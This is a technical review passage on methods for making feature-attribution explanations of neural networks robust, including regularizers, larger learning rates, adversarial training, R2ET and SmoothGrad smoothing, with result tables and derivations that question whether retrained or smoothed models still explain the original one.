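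In *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020) objected that ART fails when the object is darker than its background, because making the scores resemble the image then moves them onto bright pixels outside the object. They also objected that Robust Attribution Regularization treats a change of a given size the same on important and unimportant pixels. Their method penalizes changes that weaken or reverse a pixel's score. When a change strengthens a score, the penalty is heavier on pixels that already mattered most. Another term concentrates the correct class's scores on a few pixels and spreads the strongest wrong class's scores evenly. Training takes up to 25% longer than with Robust Attribution Regularization.

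The table compares these methods on a dataset of flower photographs. "Overlap" is the share of the most important pixels that are still among the most important after an attacker tries to change the explanation.

| Network | Training | Accuracy | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ResNet | Ordinary | 86.8% | 8.1% |
| Small ResNet | Adversarial | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| Small ResNet | Robust Attribution Regularization | 82.4% | 66.3% |
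| Small ResNet | Sarkar and colleagues | 83.1% | 69.5% |
| Wide ResNet | Ordinary | 93.9% | 38.2% |
| Wide ResNet | Adversarial | 92.6% | 80.8% |
| Wide ResNet | ART | 93.2% | 79.8% |
| Wide ResNet | Sarkar and colleagues | 90.3% | 95.5% |

Adversarial training alone accounts for most of the gain on the small network, and on the wide one it does as well as ART. The network also matters a great deal, since ordinary training gives an overlap of 8% on one and 38% on the other. The accuracy losses on the small network are hard to judge because the test set has only 136 images, so the fall from 86.8% to 82.4% is a difference of six images. On Fashion-MNIST, a larger dataset of clothing images, Robust Attribution Regularization reduced accuracy from 90.9% to 85.4%.

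In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it for 5,000 more steps. One of their penalties limits how much an attack can change the Grad-CAM map, a coarse heatmap computed from one of the network's internal layers. Another pulls the map towards a greyscale copy of the image, much as ART does with the gradient. Training took 16% longer. On one set of object photographs, accuracy rose from 98.7% to 99.7%, and from 39% to 98% under attack. Accuracy on unaltered images fell slightly in some other sets, for example from 86.0% to 85.2% at one wildlife camera. Their main comparison measures accuracy and explanation quality, but not how much steadier the heatmaps became.

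### Penalties on curvature

Since curvature limits how much the slope can change, another option is to penalize curvature and leave the explanation method out of the objective. The difficulty is cost. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the full table of second derivatives has about 23 billion entries. A program can instead estimate the curvature in one direction $v$ by comparing two slopes a small distance $h$ apart:

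$$\frac{\nabla f(x+hv)-\nabla f(x)}{h}$$

Training then has to work out how this estimate depends on every weight, at every step.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, compared several ways of reducing curvature. The one they call explicit curvature regularization actually penalizes the squared size of the input gradient, so it acts on second derivatives only indirectly. A model with one input and two classes shows the connection. If its score is $wx$ and it gives the correct class probability $p$, the second derivative of $-\log p$ is

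$$w^2\,p(1-p)$$

For a given $p$, halving the slope $w$ therefore quarters the curvature. They explained log-probabilities throughout, rather than the raw scores that most explanation software uses, partly because log-probabilities are curved even in a ReLU network.

### Larger learning rates

The main proposal from Mehrpanah and colleagues is to train with a larger learning rate instead of a penalty. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. They first link it to how sensitive the output is to the weights, and then link that sensitivity to how sensitive the output is to the inputs.

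Take a single weight $w$ near a minimum where the loss is $aw^2/2$, so that $a$ is the curvature. The slope is $aw$, and a step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weight to

$$w-\eta a w=(1-\eta a)\,w$$

The weight settles only if $a$ is less than $2/\eta$. Otherwise each step overshoots the minimum by at least as much as the last. With a learning rate of 0.005, training can settle where the curvature is as high as 400. With a rate of 0.5, the limit is 4. Researchers call training near this limit the edge of stability. For stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from small random batches, a theorem by Wu and Su gives a similar limit for whole networks:

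$$\mathrm{tr}(G_\theta)\le\frac{2}{\eta}$$

The matrix $G_\theta$ approximates the table of second derivatives with respect to the weights, and $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of its diagonal entries. The theorem assumes squared-error loss and a stable minimum.

Weights and inputs are linked because the first layer multiplies them together. If $f=\varphi(wx)$, its slope is $\varphi'(wx)\,w$ in the input and $\varphi'(wx)\,x$ in the weight, so

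$$\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\right)^2=\frac{x^2}{w^2}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^2$$

Low sensitivity to the weight then means low sensitivity to the input, unless $x$ is small compared with $w$. In a network with $L$ layers, the factor $x^2/w^2$ becomes

$$c(x)=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{\|h_{l-1}(x)\|^2}{\|\theta_l\|^2\,\|\nabla_x h_{l-1}(x)\|^2}$$

where $\theta_l$ is the weights of layer $l$ and $h_{l-1}$ is what that layer receives from the one before. Combining the two steps puts a ceiling of $2/(\eta\,c(x))$ on the expected input curvature.

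The proposition compares two solutions of the same network, $\Theta_1^*$ and $\Theta_2^*$, reached with constant learning rates $\eta_1<\eta_2$. It has three assumptions:

1. Training has nearly converged and is in the stable regime that the theorem describes.
2. The loss has continuous second derivatives in both the weights and the inputs.
3. The factor $c(x)$ does not fall as the learning rate rises.

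Then, on average over the randomness of training,

$$\mathbb E[\lambda_{\max}(H_x(\Theta_2^*))]\lesssim\mathbb E[\lambda_{\max}(H_x(\Theta_1^*))]$$

where $\lambda_{\max}(H_x)$ is the largest curvature in any input direction.

The proof shows only that the ceiling on the curvature is lower at a larger learning rate, which doesn't guarantee that the curvature itself is lower. If $c(x)$ is 1 and the ceilings are 400 and 4, the curvature could still be 1 at the small learning rate and 3 at the large one. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the distance between the curvature and its ceiling shrinks as the learning rate rises, but in this example it shrinks from 399 to 1 while the curvature goes up. They also warn that the relationship may not hold for adaptive optimizers, such as the widely used Adam. The experiments therefore matter more than the proposition, and one with a small network trained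 on handwritten digits did support the third assumption.

They trained every model from scratch. For each image, they searched for a small alteration that turned the gradient explanation as far as possible from its original direction. Apart from a tiny term that discourages changes in the prediction, their sensitivity score is $2\sin(\alpha/2)$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between the explanations for the original and altered images. A score of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 35 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6. The search took only ten steps, compared with 300 in Ghorbani and colleagues' attack, so a longer search might find larger changes.

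The table gives average results over 500 images. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Sharpness-aware minimization resembles adversarial training but alters the weights instead of the input.

| Training | ResNet-50, Imagenette: accuracy | Sensitivity | ViT-B/16, Imagenette: accuracy | Sensitivity | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10: sensitivity | ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-10: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
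| Ordinary, small learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Smooth units from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

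On Imagenette, the large learning rate gave explanations as steady as the input-gradient penalty did, with accuracy only one point lower. The penalty made training about four times slower, while the large learning rate added almost no training time. Replacing the units after training gave a sensitivity of 0.00 on ResNet-50, but accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes.

The results on CIFAR-10 were more mixed. On ResNet-18, the input-gradient penalty made explanations less stable than ordinary training did, and adversarial training produced more stable explanations than the large learning rate. The benefit also depended on the explanation method. For Integrated Gradients on ResNet-18, sensitivity rose from 0.11 to 0.14 with the large learning rate and fell to 0.07 with adversarial training.

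The choice of baseline makes the method look somewhat better than it is. On the ResNets, the "small" learning rate was 0.005 and the "large" one was 0.5. Accuracy on Imagenette was six points higher at the large rate, so a developer who had tuned the learning rate for accuracy might already be using a rate near the large one and have little left to gain. The competing methods also ran at low learning rates, because several of them failed to train at higher ones.

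The transformer results call for similar caution. Most of the ViT-B/16 versions tested used ReLU instead of the model's usual smooth GELU units. The GELU version trained with a small learning rate had the same sensitivity, 0.07, as the ReLU version trained with a large one, but its accuracy was ten points lower. A single large learning rate made training unstable, so Mehrpanah and colleagues used a rate of 0.1 for most of the network and 0.01 for its final classification layer.

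### Attention-based explanations

A vision transformer divides an image into patches. In each attention layer, every patch has weights that determine how much it draws on the others, and an attention-based explanation uses those weights as importance scores. The softmax function makes the weights positive and ensures they add up to 1.

Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the stability of these explanations depends on entropy, a measure of how evenly the attention is spread. If two patches must each have a weight of at least 0.4, the largest possible change is from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6), a distance of 0.28. Without that restriction, attention can switch from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41. Their second proposition states more generally that the lower the minimum entropy a layer can reach, the further an attacker could move its attention. Larger learning rates tend to enlarge the matrices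 that produce the attention scores, which lowers that minimum. Training that flattens the output as a function of the pixels can therefore allow larger changes in attention. Like the first proposition, the second limits what could happen but doesn't determine what an actual attack achieves.

To test whether softmax was responsible, they replaced softmax attention with a version whose weights need not add up to 1. The table gives the sensitivity of five attention-based explanations on Imagenette. Rollout and flow are two ways of tracing attention back through the layers.

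| Explanation | Softmax, small rate | Softmax, large rate | No softmax, small rate | No softmax, large rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Average over layers | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Flow | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.01 |

With softmax, the large learning rate made four of the five explanations less stable and left the fifth unchanged. The input-gradient penalty had a similar effect, while adversarial training made most of them slightly more stable. Without softmax, the large rate made three explanations more stable and one less stable, but four of the five were still less stable than with softmax and a small rate.

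The softmax baseline's explanations, however, were stable largely because they contained almost no information. Its average entropy was 5.26 out of a possible 5.27, so it spread its attention almost evenly over the whole image. Some of the instability at the larger rate may have come from the model starting to attend to particular patches.

The results on CIFAR-10 fit the theory less well. The large learning rate improved three of the five explanations even with softmax, and reduced the last layer's sensitivity from 0.91 to 0.00. Without softmax, it improved four.

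Mehrpanah and colleagues present the change to attention as a test of their theory, not a finished remedy. GELU was the only function they tried in place of softmax that gave the improvement. The change also prevents developers from reusing pretrained weights, so a company already using a softmax transformer would have to train its replacement from scratch.

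## What else retraining changes in the model

There is a short argument against reading a retrained model's explanations as explanations of the original:

1. A gradient explanation at an input depends only on the function that the model computes around that input.
2. If retraining changes the gradient explanation at some input, it has therefore changed the function around that input.
3. Equal accuracy shows that the new function is right about as often as the old one. It doesn't show that the new function relies on the same features.

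A stable explanation of the retrained model is weak evidence about the original until someone compares the two models. If a company deploys the retrained model, the explanation describes the model in use. But the company has also changed how it makes decisions, and an applicant rejected under the old model still has no explanation for that decision.

The argument doesn't show that the change is large. Removing the ripple from $x+0.1\sin(50x)$ moves no output by more than 0.1, and a bank might not care. Some change is unavoidable, though, wherever the original explanation was unstable. Let $f$ be the original model and $\tilde f$ the retrained one. For any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

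$$\|E(f,x)-E(f,x')\|\le\|E(f,x)-E(\tilde f,x)\|+\|E(\tilde f,x)-E(\tilde f,x')\|+\|E(\tilde f,x')-E(f,x')\|$$

If the original model's explanation changes by $D$ between the two inputs and the new model's changes by at most $s$, the two explanations must differ by at least $(D-s)/2$ at one of the inputs. The ripple's slope is 6 at one input and −4 at the other, so $D$ is 10. The line's slope is 1 at both, so $s$ is 0. The gap must therefore be at least 5, and it is exactly 5 at each input.

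The loan example shows why equal accuracy is such weak evidence. Suppose the discriminating bank's model is

$$0.9\times\text{gender}+0.25\times\text{taxes}$$

and retraining produces

$$0.9\times\text{gender}+0.1\times\text{income}$$

Since everyone pays 40% of income in tax, both models give every real applicant the same score. Yet one model's explanation lists taxes and the other's lists income, and both explanations are correct. The models would give different scores only to an applicant who paid some other share of income in tax.

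Anders and colleagues proved that real data leave most of a model's slopes undetermined. The bank that hid its discrimination used this freedom to produce a misleading explanation, and an honest developer can use the same freedom to produce a steady one. An outsider who sees only that test accuracy held up can't tell which purpose the retraining served.

### How adversarial training chooses between equally good models

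Adversarial training changes a model's explanations even though its objective has no term for them, as a short calculation shows. Let $\ell(x)$ be the prediction loss at input $x$, and suppose the attacker can change each feature by at most $\varepsilon$.

1. A small alteration $\delta$ changes the loss by about $\sum_i \delta_i\,\partial\ell/\partial x_i$.
2. To raise the loss as much as possible, the attacker moves every feature by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises it. Feature $i$ then adds $\varepsilon\,|\partial\ell/\partial x_i|$.
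3. Adding these up gives

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta)\;\approx\;\ell(x)+\varepsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Adversarial training therefore acts like ordinary training with a penalty on the sum of the absolute input gradients. This approximation is accurate only when $\varepsilon$ is small enough that curvature has little effect.

With this penalty, adversarial training would select the loan model that uses income over the one that uses taxes. The two models give real applicants the same scores, so their penalties differ only because of their summed absolute weights, which are 1.00 for the model with income and 1.15 for the model with taxes. If the limit were on the Euclidean size of the alteration instead, the penalty would be on the Euclidean length of the gradient, and the best choice would be a mixture, 0.086 × income + 0.034 × taxes.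 Real applicants would still get the same scores, but what the explanation lists after gender would depend on the kind of attack the developer had in mind.

The summed absolute values also favor sparse explanations, in which a few features have most of the score. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes. (A saliency map is a feature attribution drawn as a picture.) Their theorem lets the number of training examples $n$ and the number of hidden units grow while the attack limit $\varepsilon$ and the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, shrink in proportion to each other. The limit mustn't shrink too fast: $\varepsilon=n^{-1/3}$ with $n$ hidden units is slow enough. The trained networks, or at least a subsequence of them, then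 converge to a classifier that minimizes

$$\int\|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,p(x)\,dx+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

among all those with the lowest possible expected loss. Here $p$ is the density of the data, $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ measures how large the weights must be to build $f$, and $\alpha$ is the limiting ratio of weight decay to attack limit.

Every candidate in that minimization predicts equally well, so the penalty only determines which one training produces, as premise 3 describes. Lunk and colleagues illustrate this with points on a square. In the middle of the square the labels are coin flips, so the data favor no classifier over another there, and the best possible accuracy overall is 80%. Ordinary training produced a jagged boundary through the middle. Training against per-feature attacks produced a boundary mostly parallel to the axes, so that crossing it depends on one feature at a time.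 Training against Euclidean attacks produced a roughly diagonal boundary that used both features.

The theorem covers a variant of adversarial training that matches the usual form only for certain loss functions. It doesn't cover deep networks, but experiments on them agree with it. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Lunk and colleagues found that small attack limits made the gradients smaller and sparser and left accuracy close to that of ordinary training. Shrinking every score would also push more scores below a fixed threshold, so the researchers used a second measure that ignores overall size. It is 0 when all scores are equally large and 1 when only one score is nonzero. For a one-hidden-layer network that separates frogs from ships, the measure rose from 0.12 to 0.20. The maps still aren't strictly sparse, because very few scores are exactly zero.

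### Evidence that retrained models respond to different things

A sparser map might still describe a model that recognizes objects in much the same way. To test this, Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained versions of ResNet-18 on photographs from Caltech-256 and Tiny ImageNet, then damaged either the texture or the shape of the objects in the test images. They damaged texture by repainting each photograph in the style of a random painting, or by pushing every pixel value towards its minimum or maximum ("saturating" it), which leaves mainly outlines. They damaged shape by cutting each photograph into squares and shuffling them.

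Adversarial training lowers accuracy, which could by itself change the results, so the comparison includes an ordinarily trained model that was deliberately underfitted and has similar accuracy to the adversarially trained one. The last four columns of the table give accuracy on altered versions of images that the models classify correctly when unaltered. The attack limit was 8 out of 255 brightness levels for Caltech-256 and 4 for Tiny ImageNet.

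| Dataset and training | Unaltered | Repainted | Saturated | Shuffled, 4 squares | Shuffled, 16 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256, ordinary | 83% | 17% | 20% | 85% | 52% |
| Caltech-256, underfitted | 69% | 10% | 23% | 76% | 33% |
| Caltech-256, adversarial | 66% | 20% | 52% | 58% | 20% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ordinary | 72% | 7% | 2% | 67% | 25% |
| Tiny ImageNet, underfitted | 60% | 7% | 3% | 59% | 24% |
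| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial | 62% | 21% | 23% | 50% | 18% |

The adversarially trained models do better than the ordinary ones when texture is removed and worse when shape is removed. Saturation is the clearest evidence, because the underfitted models do hardly better than the ordinary ones. The result for 16 squares on Caltech-256 is less clear, since more than half of the fall from 52% to 20% also appears in the underfitted model. Zhang and Zhu also found that the adversarially trained models' saliency maps followed the objects' outlines, which fits the tests. Someone who used such a map to explain the ordinary model would conclude that it relies on outlines, when it depends more on texture. These are small convolutional networks from 2019, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current models.

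The strength of the attack used in training also affects the model's explanations. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-18 on 2,400 photographs of skin lesions to distinguish melanoma from two benign conditions, using a range of limits on the Euclidean size of the attack. Gradient maps for the same photograph differed greatly between limits. In one case, the map mostly highlighted hairs on the skin when the model was trained with a limit of 1, but highlighted the lesion at higher limits.

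Margeloiu and colleagues judged these maps by eye and found that changing only the random seed also altered them noticeably, so some of the differences may be ordinary retraining noise. They suggest that each image may have its own best attack limit, the one that gives the clearest explanation. But each limit belongs to a separately trained model, so following this suggestion would mean explaining each patient's diagnosis with whichever model produced the clearest map. A doctor who wants to know whether the hospital's model relied on hairs needs the map from that model.

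*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) measured several of these changes together by comparing ordinary and adversarial training on three image datasets. It scored the gradient maps on 1,000 test images per dataset. Concentration is the Gini index, which is higher when fewer pixels have most of the score. Output-side instability is the change in the map relative to the change in the model's raw class scores. The removal score is higher when deleting the map's highest-ranked pixels does more damage to the prediction.

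| Measure | Fashion-MNIST, ordinary → adversarial | CIFAR-10, ordinary → adversarial | Imagenette, ordinary → adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.9% → 79.9% | 90.9% → 80.5% | 96.3% → 70.8% |
| Concentration | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.49 → 0.68 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Output-side instability | 11.03 → 13.12 | 2.33 → 2.55 | 2.74 → 2.88 |
| Removal score | 0.22 → 0.21 | 0.20 → 0.23 | 0.13 → 0.13 |

Adversarial training also made the maps steadier when random noise was added to the image, so whether it made explanations more stable depends on the measure. Bhusal and colleagues recovered part of the lost output-side stability by blurring the network's internal feature maps during adversarial training, but this lowered accuracy on Imagenette further, to 66.6%.

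The accuracy figures alone show that retraining changed many decisions. On Imagenette, the model must have gone from classifying at least 25.5% of the test images correctly to misclassifying them. The map scores cover only images that every model classified correctly, so they exclude these. The removal score tests each map against its own model, so a good score for the retrained model's map is no evidence that the map fits the original model.

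Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students to rate maps for images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Average agreement with the statement "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification" was 2.02 out of 5 for ordinary training and 3.08 for adversarial training. But the adversarially trained models were about ten percentage points less accurate on unaltered images from these datasets, so the students' ratings were a poor guide to which model was more accurate.

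### Retraining while staying close to the original

A defender of retraining can grant these changes and still argue that developers can limit and measure them. *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to doing this with a method called R2ET, which aims to keep the list of most important features stable because that is what users usually see.

Let $I_i(x)$ be the gradient score of feature $i$, with the features numbered from most to least important, and let $h(x,i,j)=I_i(x)-I_j(x)$ be the gap between two scores. For a list of the top $k$ features out of $n$, R2ET minimizes

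$$\ell-\lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{n}h(x,i,j)+\lambda_2\,\|H(x)\|$$

averaged over the training inputs, where $H$ is the table of second derivatives. The middle term rewards wide gaps between the features on the list and the features off it. The last term penalizes curvature.

*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, explains why a curvature penalty isn't enough by itself. Suppose income has a score of 0.50 and debt has 0.49, and the gap between them can change by at most 1 per unit of change in the input. Changing the input by 0.01 might then swap their ranking. Halving the curvature raises this threshold only to 0.02, whereas widening the gap to 0.1 raises it to 0.1.

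R2ET can train a model from scratch or retrain an existing one, in which case it tries to preserve that model's feature ranking. Retraining lasts at most ten epochs (passes through the training data) and stops early if either predictive performance or the overlap between the original and retrained models' top features drops significantly. The table gives results for retrained models on three tabular datasets. The percentages are the share of a model's own top eight features that remain in its top eight after an attack on the explanation.

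| Training | Adult (28 features) | Bank (18 features) | COMPAS (16 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no retraining | 87.6% | 83.0% | 84.2% |
| Curvature penalty only | 92.1% | 85.2% | 85.1% |
| R2ET | 92.6% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| R2ET without the curvature penalty | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.8% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from widening the gaps. The percentages look high partly because the lists are long. On COMPAS, two random lists of eight features out of 16 would share half their entries on average. Retraining did at least as well as training from scratch in most cases, so staying near the original model doesn't seem to reduce robustness much. The stopping rule also had some effect. Two other curvature penalties couldn't preserve both the original ranking and the predictive performance on Bank, and Chen and colleagues left them out of that comparison.

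The rule is a real improvement on checking accuracy alone, but it isn't a sufficient test of closeness. Chen and colleagues give no number for a "significant" drop and don't report how much the original and retrained lists overlapped in the end. The rule also misses several kinds of change:

- **Size.** R2ET rewards wider gaps, so it pushes the model to rely more heavily on features that were already at the top. If income and debt go from 0.50 and 0.49 to 0.60 and 0.40, the ranking is the same but the model is not.
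- **Direction.** On tabular data, Chen and colleagues rank features by the absolute size of the slope. A feature that used to raise the score and now lowers it can keep its place.
- **Features below the cut.** With a list of one feature, the loan models that use taxes and income both pass, because gender comes first in each.
- **Nearby inputs.** On Adult, an attack replaces about one of the ordinary model's top eight features, and none of the best retrained model's. If the two lists agree exactly at unaltered inputs, they must disagree by about one feature at the altered ones. A check on unaltered inputs alone would report no drift.

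### What a full comparison would need

The outputs of the original and retrained models should be compared case by case on real data. When there are only two classes, two models with 90% accuracy can disagree on up to 20% of cases, and an applicant cares whether the decision about her changed. The comparison also has to cover inputs unlike the real data, such as unusual combinations of income and tax.

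Both models' attributions should then be computed at the same inputs, with the same method and settings, and compared feature by feature in sign and size. Because ordinary retraining changes explanations too, the original should also be compared with an ordinary model retrained with a new seed, to see whether the robust model's attributions differ more from the original's.

Removing features tests this more directly, provided that the tester removes the same features from each model. Chen and colleagues instead removed features according to each model's own ranking. On the Adult dataset, they had to remove 24% of the features to flip the ordinary model's decision, 32% for R2ET, and 13% for R2ET without the curvature penalty. All three models predict about equally well. The difference may come from the models or from the rankings, and removing features in the same order from every model would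 help to separate the two.

The table shows how far each of the five main studies in this section went.

| Study | Outputs on the data | Outputs off the data | Attributions at the same inputs | Removed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Zhu | Accuracy | Accuracy on repainted, saturated and shuffled images | Maps side by side | No |
| Margeloiu and colleagues | Accuracy | No | Maps side by side | Maps of the effect of covering each region |
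| Chen and colleagues | Predictive performance | Predictive performance under attack | Overlap as a stopping rule, without figures | Yes, by each model's own ranking |
| Bhusal and colleagues | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Average scores for each model | Yes, by each model's own map |
| Lunk and colleagues | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Average scores, and a few maps side by side | No |

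The main results of the five papers don't include the share of individual decisions that changed, or a numerical distance between the original model's attributions and the retrained model's. Both would be easy to compute, since anyone who has retrained a model from an existing one already has the two models and the test data.

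## Smoothing the model only when explaining it

A bank that doesn't want retraining to change its decisions can keep its deployed model and smooth only the copy it uses to compute explanations. Every applicant then gets the same decision as before, but the explanations describe the smoothed copy, which the bank doesn't use to make decisions.

### Replacing ReLU with Softplus

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, whose attack made a photograph's explanation spell out a sentence, also proposed a defence of this kind. The slope of a ReLU unit jumps from 0 to 1 as its input crosses zero, and these jumps make a ReLU network's gradient change abruptly. The defence keeps the trained weights but replaces each ReLU with a smooth approximation called Softplus:

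$$\text{softplus}_\beta(x)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1+e^{\beta x})$$

Softplus's slope rises gradually from 0 to 1. With $\beta=10$, the slope is 0.27 at an input of −0.1 and 0.73 at 0.1, where ReLU's slopes are 0 and 1. The second derivative of a unit never exceeds $\beta/4$, so a smaller $\beta$ means less curvature, but it also moves the output further from ReLU's. At an input of zero, ReLU outputs 0 and Softplus outputs $\ln 2/\beta$, or 0.07 when $\beta$ is 10.

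Such differences can accumulate over many layers. In the learning-rate experiments by Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), described earlier, replacing the units after training cut ResNet-50's accuracy on Imagenette to 10%. A larger $\beta$ keeps the outputs closer to the original but leaves more of the abrupt changes in place.

Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, objected that using one network to classify and another to explain "defeats the purpose of the explanation". The objection is strongest when the two networks disagree. If the deployed model approves an applicant whom the Softplus copy would refuse, the copy's explanation is for a refusal that never happened. Rieger and Hansen preferred to average several explanation methods on the unaltered network, but one of those methods, SmoothGrad, is open to much the same objection.

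### Why SmoothGrad explains a blurred model

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input, computes the gradient, repeats this many times and averages the gradients. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) justifies the averaging on the usual grounds that the gradient may fluctuate sharply at small scales, which makes its value at one point less meaningful than an average over nearby points. SmoothGrad leaves the network itself unchanged, but a short derivation shows that the averaging amounts to changing the model being explained.

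1. Let $z$ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every feature. The SmoothGrad explanation at $x$ is $\mathbb E[\nabla f(x+z)]$.
2. Define a blurred model whose output is the average of $f$ over noisy copies of the input:

$$f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb E[f(x+z)]$$

3. The slope of an average is the average of the slopes, so

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb E[\nabla f(x+z)]$$

The right-hand side is SmoothGrad, so the SmoothGrad explanation of $f$ is exactly the plain gradient explanation of $f_\sigma$. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) pointed this out. The same reasoning applies to *NoiseGrad* (2021), which adds the noise to the network's weights instead of the input. With plain gradients, it gives the gradient of the average output of many noisy copies of the network.

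Softplus is closely related to averaging over noise. For a single ReLU unit, the slope averaged over noise is the probability that the noisy input is positive. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the Gaussian, that probability is exactly the slope of Softplus. Wang and colleagues credit Dombrowski and colleagues with showing that, in a network with one hidden layer, replacing ReLU with Softplus gives a gradient close to the one SmoothGrad gives for the original network.

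The rippled function $f(x)=x+0.1\sin(50x)$ from the first section shows how much blurring can remove. Averaging a sine wave over Gaussian noise leaves its position unchanged and shrinks its height, which gives

$$f_\sigma(x)=x+0.1\,e^{-1250\sigma^2}\sin(50x)$$

$$f_\sigma'(x)=1+5\,e^{-1250\sigma^2}\cos(50x)$$

Without noise, the slope ranges from −4 to 6. With noise of 0.02, it still ranges from about −2 to 4, but with noise of 0.1, it is within 0.00002 of 1 everywhere. The slope of $f$ itself is 1 only at isolated points, so at this noise level SmoothGrad is in effect explaining the line $g(x)=x$.

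In practice the software averages a limited number of samples, which adds error. With noise of 0.1, each sampled slope can be anywhere between −4 and 6, so an average of 100 samples is typically off from the true value by about 0.35. Two runs on the same applicant could easily give 0.8 and 1.3.

Blurring also has no effect on a linear model, because the noise averages out. The bank that hid its discrimination by adding 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to its score would get the same misleading explanation from SmoothGrad as from the plain gradient.

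For functions with sharp bends, SmoothGrad comes with a general guarantee. Let $u$ be the noise in some direction divided by $\sigma$. The second derivative of the blurred model in that direction is

$$\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{u^2-1}{\sigma^2}\,f(x+z)\right]$$

The average of $u^2$ is 1, so the average size of $u^2-1$ is at most 2. If the model's output never exceeds $F$ in size, the curvature after blurring can't exceed $2F/\sigma^2$, a limit Wang and colleagues proved. It holds even for ReLU networks, and doubling the noise level reduces it to a quarter. But the limit can be far above the actual curvature. The line in $f$ adds no curvature, so the limit depends only on the ripple, which has $F=0.1$. At a noise level of 0.1, the limit is 20, while the actual curvature is below 0.001. At 0.02, the limit is 500, twice the curvature of $f$ before any blurring.

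Wang and colleagues also attacked explanations of image classifiers, including a pretrained ResNet-50. On most measures, SmoothGrad and a version of it with uniform noise withstood the attacks better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients.

### Whether smoothing costs faithfulness

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, proved that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model, so a robust model already has robust explanations. They also proved that combining a non-robust model with a kernel (a rule for weighting nearby inputs in an average, such as Gaussian noise) makes its explanations strictly more robust. But they argued that for any model, the more robust explanation may be less faithful, and they proved that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad. They tested their conclusions on six explanation methods and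 four network architectures.

The first result helps with gradient explanations only if "robust" means more than steady predictions, because a model's gradient can change a lot while its output barely changes. Experiments on image classifiers also give reason for caution. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, dispute the common belief that models with robust predictions also have robust explanations. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* found that adversarially trained models had more robust attributions on smaller datasets but not on larger ones.

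The trade-off is easy to see if faithfulness means closeness to the deployed model's own gradient, because the plain gradient is then perfectly faithful and smoothing can only move the explanation away from it. Ye and Farnia (2024) used this definition in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*. They proved an upper limit on the distance from the plain gradient that grows in proportion to the noise, and on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet the measured distance rose steadily as they added noise.

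Yeh and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion four years before Tan and Tian, using infidelity, their measure of how badly an explanation predicts changes in the output. The table gives their results before and after smoothing, averaged over 50 images. They rescaled the explanations before computing either measure, so the improvements don't come from smoothing making the scores smaller. MNIST contains handwritten digits. On the other two datasets, the scores include multiplication by the input.

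| Dataset and explanation | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 0.77 → 0.22 | 2.75 → 1.52 |
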